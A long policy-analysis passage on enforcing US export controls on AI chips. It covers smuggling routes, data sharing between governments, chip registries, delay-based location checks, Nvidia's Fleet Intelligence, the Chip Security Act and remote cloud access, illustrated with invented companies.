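Malaysia has some interest in cooperating. Cotton credits Malaysian officials with cracking down on diversion to protect the country's access to advanced American chips, and Malaysia wants to become a regional data centre hub. But the same ambition gives it a reason not to question investors too closely. Officials could use an ownership tool to identify data centres with hidden Chinese parents, but they would still have to decide whether to turn the investment away.

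### Acting on violations

An arrest abroad requires help from the local government, which may have no law against what happened, have too few investigators, or not want to upset a trading partner. Malaysia's permit rule addresses the lack of a local law, so an investigation there no longer has to rest on American law alone.

A government may also hold back for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In a 2025 negotiation, Trump agreed to suspend for one year a rule that would have extended restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their affiliates, as Amuse on X notes with approval. The rule would have made an ownership graph far more useful, because a proven link to a listed parent would itself have been grounds to stop a sale.

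### The weakest link

Coordination matters because smugglers can choose their route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a load of AI servers can reach China through three countries. Officials detect 60% of loads in country A, 60% in country B and 10% in country C. If smugglers know this and the routes cost the same, they all use C, and the detection rate they face is

detection rate faced = the lowest detection rate among the available routes

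| What the governments do | A | B | C | Route smugglers choose | Caught per 100 loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 60% | 10% | C | 10 |
| Give A and B better AI tools | 90% | 90% | 10% | C | 10 |
| Give C better tools | 60% | 60% | 40% | C | 40 |
| Give C much better tools | 60% | 60% | 80% | A or B | 60 |

Better tools in A and B catch no additional loads, because nobody is smuggling there. Raising C's detection rate to 40% quadruples the number of loads caught, but raising it past 60% adds nothing more until A and B also improve.

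The change may be bigger than the table shows, because it can make smuggling unprofitable. Suppose that a load costs $1 million, sells in China for $1.5 million, and is a total loss if officials detect it. The average profit on a load is

(1 − detection rate) × sale price − cost

Suppose a smuggler buys a load for $1 million, sells it for $1.5 million, and loses all of it if caught. The smuggler makes an average of $350,000 per load at 10% detection, breaks even at one third, and loses $100,000 at 40%, so a sensible smuggler would stop at that rate. But scarcity raises prices, and if the same load sold for $2 million, smugglers would still make $200,000 on average at 40% detection.

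The model fails when smugglers can't compare or switch routes as easily as it assumes. If they know nothing about detection rates and pick a country at random, they face the average rate of 43%. Better tools that raise detection to 90% in both A and B would then increase that average to 63%. Switching to country C could also force smugglers to move smaller loads, because C may have no data centres large enough to explain an order worth $100 million.

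It also fails when the routes pass through the same stage. All the servers may come from the same few builders, so a check at the builders would affect every route. If that check stopped 30% of smugglers' orders whatever their destination, and country C caught 10% of the rest, the overall detection rate through C would be 37%, almost as high as if C had the better tools.

Finally, an arrest in A may lead investigators to a network that also works in C. The model treats each load as separate, so it undervalues good enforcement in the stronger countries.

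The assumption that smugglers can switch routes is at least partly true for AI chips. Kondi traced routes through Vietnam and India as well as Malaysia. If Malaysia's permits work well, some of that trade will probably move to a neighbour. This is a reason to give AI tools first to the countries with the weakest enforcement. Stanley-Lockman suggested that smaller states could use them to strengthen their licensing and enforcement. But the countries with the weakest enforcement may also have the poorest records for the tools to search, and BIS is likely to get the best tools first.

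### From data to an arrest

AI would improve enforcement between countries only if five conditions all hold. Records of the diversion must exist, governments must be able to pool them, the tools must find reliable leads in them, other governments must trust those leads, and somebody must act on them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers divert 100 loads. Useful records exist for 70% of them, governments can pool those records half the time, and the tool flags 90% of the loads it can see. Other governments accept half the flags and act on half of those they accept. The result is

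100 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = about 8 loads stopped

A perfect tool would raise this to about 9, while pooling all the records would raise it to about 16. Governments that already have a fairly good tool would therefore gain much more from work on the other stages.

Records are less dependable for sales inside one country, which customs offices don't see, and even less dependable for AI software. Brockmann notes that transfers of models and training data are much less visible to the authorities than transfers of goods, so investigators need special methods such as audits that use digital forensics. Permit rules like Malaysia's help with chips.

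Governments fail to pool trade data for reasons of law, commerce and secrecy. Even the US departments that review licences together struggle to share their files. A foreign customs service has more reason to hold back, because its import records would show an American agency what local firms buy and from whom.

The tools can produce useful leads if officials search a risky group of shipments, such as the AI servers going to Southeast Asia in the earlier example. Trust between governments and action on those leads are harder to achieve, and better software would do little to improve either.

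### Matching lists without showing them

Cryptography can solve part of the problem of pooling data. Private set intersection lets two agencies find the names that appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. The method isn't AI, although AI tools may produce the lists.

Suppose an American agency suspects Pasir Lima and a firm called Kelana Data, while Malaysian customs suspects Pasir Lima and Merah Logistics. The agencies turn the names into numbers using a public rule, which gives Pasir Lima 2, Kelana 6 and Merah 10. Each also picks a secret number, 3 for the Americans and 7 for the Malaysians.

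1. Each agency raises the numbers on its own list to the power of its secret, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The Americans turn 2 and 6 into 8 and 9. The Malaysians turn 2 and 10 into 13 and 14. They swap the results.
2. Each agency does the same to the numbers it has received, using its own secret. The Malaysians turn 8 and 9 into 12 and 4. The Americans turn 13 and 14 into 12 and 7.
3. The agencies swap these results too, in the same order. Both lists contain 12, in the place that belongs to Pasir Lima.

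The method works because the order of the two steps doesn't matter. Raising 2 to the power of 3 and then 7 gives the same result as 7 and then 3, so a name on both lists always ends up as the same number. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the secrets by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical, so the Americans never learn that Merah is on the Malaysian list.

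The method finds only exact matches, so "Pasir Lima Systems" and "PASIR LIMA SYS. BERHAD" would produce unrelated numbers unless the agencies standardized the names first or used company registration numbers. An agency could also cheat by adding names only to find out whether the other agency has them. From a match, each agency learns only that the other is interested in Pasir Lima. To learn why, its officials have to ask, and the other agency's officials must be allowed to answer.

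### Sharing risk scores

Governments could instead keep their records and share only a score for each firm, which each government would produce by running its own tool on its own data. This reveals less about commerce, but the scores are easy to misread. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of diversion in one country and a place in the riskiest fifth of firms in another.

One government's score can also depend on another's. In the risky group of server shipments, smugglers divert 2%, and a flag multiplies the odds of diversion by 90. One flag raises the probability from 2% to about 65%, and a second flag from an independent tool would raise it to more than 99%. But if Malaysia's tool counts an American flag as a warning sign, it could flag Pasir Lima because the Americans did. If the Americans then took this as confirmation, both governments would believe that the probability was 99% when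 it was still 65%.

To prevent this, each government would have to say what its score is based on, at least in broad terms such as "ownership records" or "flag from a partner". Doing so would reveal some of what the scores were meant to conceal.

### Distrust of a tool that one power built

Other governments have reason to distrust an American enforcement tool. It might miss violations that Washington prefers to ignore, treat Chinese ownership as proof of guilt, or send their data to the United States. It would also assess sales by firms that compete with American ones, so the Dutch could reasonably wonder whether it scored ASML's customers more harshly than those of Applied Materials.

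In *Part III* of a study of chips with built-in limits, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss the closely related problem that even published designs may hide deliberate flaws. They recall speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. They say countries could review an existing design and demand a reason for every choice in it, or design a new one together. A device could also contain two security processors, built by rival blocs to the same specification, and shut down if they gave different answers.

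Some of this carries over to AI software. Countries can review ordinary code line by line, but nobody can read a trained model's weights that way, so a review would have to rely on tests. Governments could run the software on their own test cases, including lawful Chinese-owned firms, and measure how often it flagged them. They could also keep the software on their own computers so that no data left the country.

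Using two rival processors works less well for investigative leads, because two sound AI tools will often disagree about a suspicious company, whereas two security processors with the same specification should always agree. If governments acted only when both tools flagged a firm, each bloc could protect its own smugglers by building a tool that ignored them. Two tools are more useful for finding cases that people should review, with an agreed rule for who reviews them.

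### AI as judge

Participants in workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in 2017 suggested going further and using AI to adjudicate alleged arms control violations, according to Stanley-Lockman. Her own proposal for human sign-off also covers adjudication.

An adjudicator has to establish what happened, decide whether it broke the rule, and settle what should follow. If the United States accused Malaysia of letting Pasir Lima's servers go to Shenzhen, an AI system could help establish the facts by checking freight weights, power use and company records in several languages. It would have more trouble deciding whether a rule was broken. Under the House version of the MATCH Act, for example, American officials would judge whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as their own. That judgment depends partly on evidence and partly on how much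 difference is tolerable, and trade data can't settle the second part.

The last step, deciding on a consequence, is political. A government that loses a case decided by an AI system can say the system was biased, and it would have better grounds if the other side built it. A human panel faces the same complaint, but the parties can help choose its members, and the members can explain their reasons.

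Discretion could be an AI judge's one real advantage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss an AI system that both sides trust to inspect something secret without revealing it. Such a system might read a data centre's confidential records, report only whether the centre had complied, and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember what he saw. Scher and Thiergart caution that this needs favourable developments in AI technology, and both sides would first have to agree on a system and on the computers that run it. Using AI as an inspector that answers one narrow question seems more realistic than using it as a judge.

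### Treaties, chip registries and the nuclear comparison

Governments could agree on a stronger system instead of adding tools to today's patchwork. Members would apply the same chip export controls, refuse sales to countries outside the agreement, and keep a common registry of chips. The MATCH Act has some of these features, such as common controls and penalties for countries that don't join, but under it one government would write the rules and judge everybody's compliance.

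Aarne and Petrie propose an international body that would register chip factories, the most powerful AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Such a registry would help with a problem that runs through all the estimates of smuggling, which is that nobody knows the total. Suppose that factories report making 1,000,000 chips, inspectors find 930,000 in declared data centres, and owners prove that they scrapped 20,000. Then 50,000 are missing:

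missing chips = chips made − chips found − chips scrapped

The governments still wouldn't know where those chips were, but they would know how many to look for. Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's servers had the same purpose for one company. AI could help match serial numbers, read inspection photographs and pick data centres for surprise visits, but the registry depends mostly on factories reporting honestly and governments letting inspectors in.

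Scher and Thiergart would also track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, while a data centre can be hard to find, and several small ones can increasingly work together as one. They think inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They add that export controls make this easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to agree.

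People often compare such proposals with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Suppliers of nuclear goods later agreed on common export rules and generally refuse to sell to countries that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to chips in return for registration and inspection.

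The nuclear comparison is useful mainly for this bargain, and less so as a guide to what inspectors would have to find. Nuclear inspectors treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, a figure that is roughly stable. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as training methods improve, so a limit that is safe this year may not be next year. Aarne and Petrie accept this and propose to monitor and renegotiate the thresholds. Their system could tolerate small amounts of unregistered computing power because they expect the greatest risks to come from the most powerful models. Unlike plutonium, chips are also ordinary commercial goods, made by the million for customers with no interest in weapons.

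Membership is a bigger difference. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and supported the treaty. Today's chip controls are aimed at China, the country a global registry would most need to include. China has little reason to report its chips to a group that refuses to sell it better ones. Selling it better chips in return would defeat much of the purpose of the controls, but if the group offered nothing, Chinese factories could go on making chips outside the registry.

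The nuclear treaty also never covered every country. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and then tested a nuclear weapon. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to search for violations and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear technology. Enforcement would then depend again on what a few powerful governments choose to reveal, and on whether the others believe them.

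## Location: proving where a chip is after it is sold

A registry would tell officials where each AI chip is supposed to be, but someone would still have to check that it is there. Officials can visit a data centre, watch it on video or ask the owner to send in a chip. Another option is to send the chip a message over the internet and time its answer. In this section AI chips are the restricted item, and the timing check uses no AI.

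### A challenge, a signed reply and a stopwatch

Delay-based location verification, which some sources call ping-based, works because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose officials want to check a chip belonging to Pasir Lima Systems, the invented front company that orders 400 AI servers for a data centre in Johor and sends them on to Shenzhen. Johor is next to Singapore, so the officials use a trusted server in Singapore, called a landmark.

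1. The landmark picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts its clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends the result back.
3. The landmark stops its clock and checks that this particular chip signed this particular number.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Nobody can reuse an old reply, because the number is new each time. Another computer can't answer for the chip without its key. The landmark does all the timing, so the owner can't change the measurement by tampering with the server's clock.

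The distance has an upper limit:

distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond. If a chip replies to a message from Singapore in 8 milliseconds, it is at most 8 × 200 ÷ 2 = 800 km away, where we divide by two because the message goes out and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and the chip can't be there.

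The real distance is usually much smaller than the limit because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment takes time to pass a message on, and the chip takes time to sign it. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. A chip in Johor, 30 km from the landmark, could reply in 0.3 milliseconds over a perfect connection but might well take several. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest one.

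Radio signals and lasers in open air or space travel faster than light in fibre, at close to 300,000 km a second. At that speed, a chip that replies within 8 milliseconds can be at most 1,200 km away, and a reply from Shenzhen would still take more than 17 milliseconds. A cautious system would assume the higher speed, which would not change the answer here.

### Why a smuggler can only make a chip look further away

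Anyone who controls the network around a chip can delay its reply, but nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little about its location. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 30 milliseconds, the chip is within 3,000 km. That range includes Shenzhen, but a chip in nearby Johor with a badly routed connection could reply just as slowly.

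Officials should therefore write the rule so that owners have to show that each chip is close to its registered address. A smuggler who slowed the replies would then fail the test. If officials instead acted only when a landmark in Hong Kong got a quick reply from a chip, proving that it was in southern China, a smuggler could avoid being caught by slowing every reply.

Relaying messages through a computer in Singapore doesn't help the smuggler either, because the challenge still has to reach the chip in Shenzhen and the signed reply has to come back.

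Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders could also shorten delays by using private fibre and very fast connections. Replies would still be bound by the physical limit, but they could arrive within a badly chosen threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary internet traffic between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 40 milliseconds and officials accept any reply within 35. A reply over a private line that took 28 milliseconds would pass, but it would fail if the threshold were 8.

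The method also relies on the chip keeping its key secret, because another computer in Johor with a copy of the key can answer in the chip's place. Someone who takes over a landmark can also falsify its measurements. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific location and placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, which would make both delays and a single corrupted landmark easier to notice.

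### How precise the check is

Satellite positioning such as GPS would be far more precise than measuring signal delay, but it is easier to fake. A GPS receiver works out its position from signals that a nearby transmitter can imitate, and the receiver would be in the hands of the person under suspicion. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the delay method, accepts the lower precision for this reason.

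The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for mandatory location checks, gives about 50 miles. By the formula above, 20 miles (32 km) corresponds to a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds and 50 miles (80 km) to 0.8 milliseconds. Either accuracy would require a landmark in or near the same city as the chip and a connection with very little added delay.

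A location check with an error of 20 miles can't identify which building a chip is in or even, in some places, which country. The centres of Singapore and Johor Bahru, for example, are less than 20 miles apart. But Shenzhen is about 1,600 miles from Singapore, so the check can easily distinguish a chip in Johor Bahru from one in Shenzhen.

Proving a chip's location is harder in Vietnam because Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out all of China. This matters because Kondi traced smuggling routes through Vietnam, and it is one reason to build many landmarks rather than a few.

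A chip's location also doesn't show who owns or uses it. Every chip would still pass the test if Pasir Lima sold its servers to a Chinese-owned firm across town or rented them remotely to a customer in China.

### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay checks with older ways of locating chips. Their ratings are again judgements rather than test results. CSET's judgements of the main methods mostly match theirs.

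| Method | What happens | Effectiveness, Avellar and Grunewald | Intrusiveness, Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all criteria, CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and looks at the chips | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches through cameras or directs a live tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Return request | The owner sends selected chips to a nearby office | High | Relatively invasive | No |
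| Delay-based check | A landmark times signed replies | High | Not invasive | Yes |

On-site inspections are thorough but expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would keep them for high-risk exports and cases where another check has found something odd. A visit can also be staged, as allegedly happened with replicas in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check visitors' and staff credentials against a list sent in advance, look for altered labels and make sure the equipment works. The best defence is probably to have a sample of chips sign a challenge during the visit, because a replica with a copied serial number has no key to sign with.

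Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending a rule that requires certain approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months. Even a rough idea can help, since inspectors don't need a list of serial numbers to suspect a building that is too small to hold the chips its owner bought.

Video costs less than a visit because nobody has to travel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras in tamper-evident cases to watch nuclear material. For chips, Avellar and Grunewald would place the cameras so that each is in view of another, and add laser scanners that detect movement around the equipment. A forger would then have to fool several systems at once. Avellar and Grunewald still rate video below a visit because the feeds could be AI-generated.

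The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Chip inspections can fail in the same way if inspectors only count the chips in the registered building while the missing ones run somewhere else.

Return requests work by sampling. Officials pick some serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The chance of catching a dishonest owner depends on how many chips they ask for:

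chance of picking at least one missing chip = 1 − (share of chips still there)^(chips requested)

Suppose Pasir Lima has 400 servers with eight chips each, 3,200 in total, and has sent a tenth of the chips to China. Ten requests would have a 65% chance of including a missing chip, and 22 requests would have a 90% chance. If it has sent them all, one request is enough.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that these requests would add only a small fraction to the chips that data centres already replace. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate Pasir Lima would replace about 14 chips a year, so 22 requests would more than double its replacements. The requests would still cover under 1% of its chips, and a smaller share at a larger data centre, since the number needed for a 90% chance hardly depends on the size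 of the site.

CSET, which calls these mail-in inspections, doesn't think they are secure enough. The deadline may partly explain the disagreement. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an owner with 48 hours to respond could bring a few chips back, while a check that requires a reply within 8 milliseconds leaves no time to move them. Avellar and Grunewald partly address this by requiring owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to ship from another country. Chips sent by post could also be swapped, so embassy staff would need training and equipment to recognise a chip with a false serial number.

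### CSET's comparison of methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the most detailed attempt so far to choose between the methods. Feldgoise explained the work in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The researchers sorted the methods into five groups: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks a chip connects to, and checks based on signal delay.

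A method for locating a chip has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Feldgoise, only physical inspections and delay-based checks currently meet all four criteria. The other methods all fall short on security, and some are also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, modelling what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

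The 10 million scenarios are combinations of assumptions, not observed shipments. The ranking doesn't depend on the exact value of any input that the researchers varied, but it could still be wrong if the scenarios share a mistaken assumption, such as one about what happens when a smuggled chip never connects to the internet. Still, the ranking makes sense, because checking one more chip electronically costs almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to every new site.

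Estimates of the total cost differ. IAPS estimates that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, who draw on the same research, give less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Spread over 100,000 chips, $12.5 million a year is $125 per chip, and the chips typically sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. At a hypothetical $5,000 per inspection, the same money would pay for 2,500 inspections, more than all the end-use checks BIS made in fiscal 2025.

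CSET proposes first letting companies use any method that meets the criteria. After a testing period, BIS could either make one method compulsory or keep the choice open. Only two methods currently qualify, so companies' choice would be limited.

CSET also recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and report any that are not there. BIS, the chip designer or a trusted outside organisation could do this. If each owner reported its own chips, the system would rely on resellers to report chips they had themselves sold to smugglers. For the same reason, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, because a chip company might not want to discover that a good customer is a smuggler.

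Despite the favourable cost result, CSET's conclusion is cautious. Feldgoise and his colleagues expect location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think the limitations have had too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### Chips that never answer

A chip can answer a challenge only if it has power and a network connection. It has neither during shipping and storage, when smugglers most often need to move it, so delay-based checks cannot locate it then.

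Pasir Lima's servers stay in Malaysia for only a week or two, and nobody switches them on there. If officials give a buyer 30 days after delivery to bring its chips online, they would not notice that the chips were still offline until two or three weeks after the servers had left. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a similar real allegation, in which US authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 and accused him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with papers listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations.

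Hidden trackers can cover part of this gap. US authorities have secretly put them in some shipments of AI chips that they suspected were going to China, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025), which relays a Reuters report. Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others much smaller. Officials used them only in selected shipments already under investigation, so they help build cases against known suspects but can't find unknown ones.

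Officials could treat a chip's failure to respond to a location check as a lead, provided that a registry lists which chips should respond. But a chip may fail to respond for many innocent reasons. It may be in a distributor's stock, in a data centre that is waiting for an electricity connection, or broken. A bank or a defence ministry may also keep its computers off the internet for security, so officials would need to visit instead.

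The number of chips that fail to report, and when they do so, helps to separate these cases. At the replacement rate in the American study, a site with 3,200 chips would lose about 14 a year to faults, scattered over time. If all 3,200 failed to report after delivery, faults could not explain it. An unfinished building could, but an inspector can check that in one visit.

A lead may still be useful after the chips have gone. If sellers had to stop supplying any customer whose chips did not report their location for 30 days, a smuggler might lose access after the first large delivery. The rule would have much less effect on a smuggler who used a new shell company for each order.

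Location checks also don't stop a chip from working once it has reached China. That would require its makers to build in a way to disable it, which is a different and more contentious idea. The checks don't cover chips sold before the software existed unless the owner installs an update, which smugglers have no reason to do.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia publicly resisted mandatory tracking but developed a version of the technology itself. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes an early form, which Nvidia had demonstrated privately but not yet released. Customers could choose to install it, and it measured communication delays between the chip and servers run by Nvidia, using security functions in the company's latest chips. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking at support for the older Hopper and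 Ampere generations.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly meant to help data centres monitor their equipment. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on a report by The Register, explains that each data-centre chip carries a digital certificate from the time it is made. The software collects the chip's power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay, and sends this data, signed with the chip's certificate, to Nvidia's verification server.

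Nvidia made the tool a condition of business in stages. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), a Russian-language article relaying Bloomberg, reports that in early November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get preferential access to scarce chips, which gave companies a real incentive to join. At that point the system did not automatically send Nvidia the location of the hardware, and it was unclear whether existing partners would have to join.

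On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin 2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia would be able to confirm the identity and location of these companies' hardware when BIS inspects them. Nvidia also plans its own physical checks after delivery. The announcement came three days before senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance with export controls.

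Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This is a large trial, though Epoch's middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is about four times as large. The chips covered so far are also unlikely to be typical, because most of their owners installed the software when it was optional, and smugglers would have been the least likely to do so.

Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, Voltgrid News reports, and it has not published its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar. Enforcement and penalties matter more than the accuracy of the timing measurements, because the requirement achieves nothing if a neocloud never installs the software and Nvidia keeps selling to it.

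The requirement also covers only neoclouds, which rent out their servers. Nvidia could insist on Fleet Intelligence if Pasir Lima said it planned to do that, but the requirement as announced would not apply if Pasir Lima said it wanted the servers for its own research. A condition on every exported chip would close this gap, but only a government can impose one on all chip companies.

CSET's concern about conflicts of interest also applies here, because Nvidia sells the chips, wrote the software, runs the servers and decides what happens to customers who fail the test. BIS inspections provide some outside control, but they would have to be frequent enough for inspectors to notice chips that left soon after the previous check.

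### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original version covered AI chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would have had to equip them with "chip security mechanisms", such as regular check-ins with a server, and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

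The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.

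The bill would let Commerce choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. It doesn't require delay-based checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals as the options. If Commerce accepted company attestations, which are statements by the firm itself rather than signed replies from a chip, Pasir Lima could meet the requirement by signing a false form.

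The bill also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". So if the industry persuaded Commerce that delay-based checks were not feasible when the bill became law, the department would have a reason to settle for something weaker.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that audits only have to be "periodic". A smuggler who knows when the inspector is coming can move equipment into or out of the building beforehand. The quoted passage allows Commerce to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige it to. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long, though Commerce could act sooner, and Nvidia's timetable suggests that the software itself need not take a year.

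The bill also requires chip makers to share credible information about diversion and requires the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

In early December congressional leaders approved adding the Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. People familiar with the talks said the bills had changed little, but Congress had not released the text or held a final vote. If the president signs the defence bill by the end of the year and it keeps the one-year deadline, Commerce will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

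Eastland describes the Act as requiring a mechanism for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If that summary is accurate, Commerce could accept inventory tools, which CSET found were not secure enough. The law's value would then depend largely on the rules Commerce writes.

### The dispute over tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives answered the proposal in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America relayed the interview on 13 November.

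Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. The account rests on one politician's recollection of private meetings, and he wants the bill to pass. But Nvidia itself gave stronger evidence two weeks later, when it told foreign cloud companies to install software that does much of what the association had called potentially infeasible. Avellar and Grunewald also note that researchers had already made a basic version work on the older H100.

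It is still fair to call the technology untested, because software that works on 100,000 chips whose owners cooperate may not work against a smuggler with money and engineers. The accuracy figures of 20 and 50 miles also don't show how the system would perform on poor connections in countries with few landmarks.

*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Tech Policy Press, May 2025) argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's regional customers or belong to a cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. The point about context is right, since location checks can't tell these two cases apart. But export control officials don't need real-time tracking. A weekly or monthly check would be enough to show that a chip had left the country, and one landmark can check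 thousands of chips.

Nvidia has objected most strongly on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety replies that a delay check is not a backdoor, which it defines as hidden, undocumented access to a system. It adds that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. But the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring such mechanisms, which leaves companies free to add them.

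The check can be very simple because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. Security specialists cited by TRT World think designers can build it without compromising the chip or customers' confidential data. Some risk remains because the software that responds to the check has to run on the server and accept updates, and any program can have flaws. Data centres already accept that risk when they install Nvidia's drivers, so the extra risk is probably small if the software does only this.

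Foreign buyers may still distrust location verification. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Chinese firms that smuggle chips would object to any tracking, so their government's suspicion is weak evidence of a technical flaw. Lawful customers in Malaysia or the Gulf have more reason to worry, because they would rely on an American company to limit what the software collects. Publishing the source code would partly address this worry, as would having an independent body run the landmarks, which CSET recommends.

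The privacy problem comes mostly from collecting data other than location. A delay check reveals that a chip is within some distance of a landmark, which is usually already in a lawful buyer's export papers. Fleet Intelligence also collects power use, temperature and configuration. Someone who could see a whole cluster's power use over several weeks might be able to tell when its owner was training a large model. A government could avoid this by requiring only the signed reply and its timing, and leaving other monitoring optional.

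An independent trial could settle several of these disagreements. Testers could put a few hundred chips in known places, some of them close to a border, while a second team tries to disguise the chips' locations or stop them from responding. The results would show how often the system missed a moved chip and how often it wrongly flagged an honest owner. CSET's proposed testing period would be a good time for the trial, before Commerce fixes a method for every exported chip.

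## Remote access: using a chip without importing it

Location checks can't show who is using a chip, and cloud companies rent chips to customers who may be in another country. In this section, AI is mostly what governments restrict, though cloud companies might also use AI software to check their customers.

Tiram Cloud, another invented company, is an honest business with 200 servers in a hall in Johor. Each server holds eight Nvidia H100s, and Tiram has a US licence for all of them. A Malaysian bank rents half the servers. In June the bank's contract ends, and a Singapore company called Selat Compute rents the same 100 servers. Selat belongs to Ninth Harbour Technology, the Shenzhen firm that could not get a licence to buy such machines. Ninth Harbour's engineers upload their data from Shenzhen, train a model in Johor and download the result.

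Only Tiram's customer list changes between May and July. The landmark in Singapore still gets the same quick, signed replies, and an inspector who visits the hall finds 1,600 working chips with the right serial numbers.

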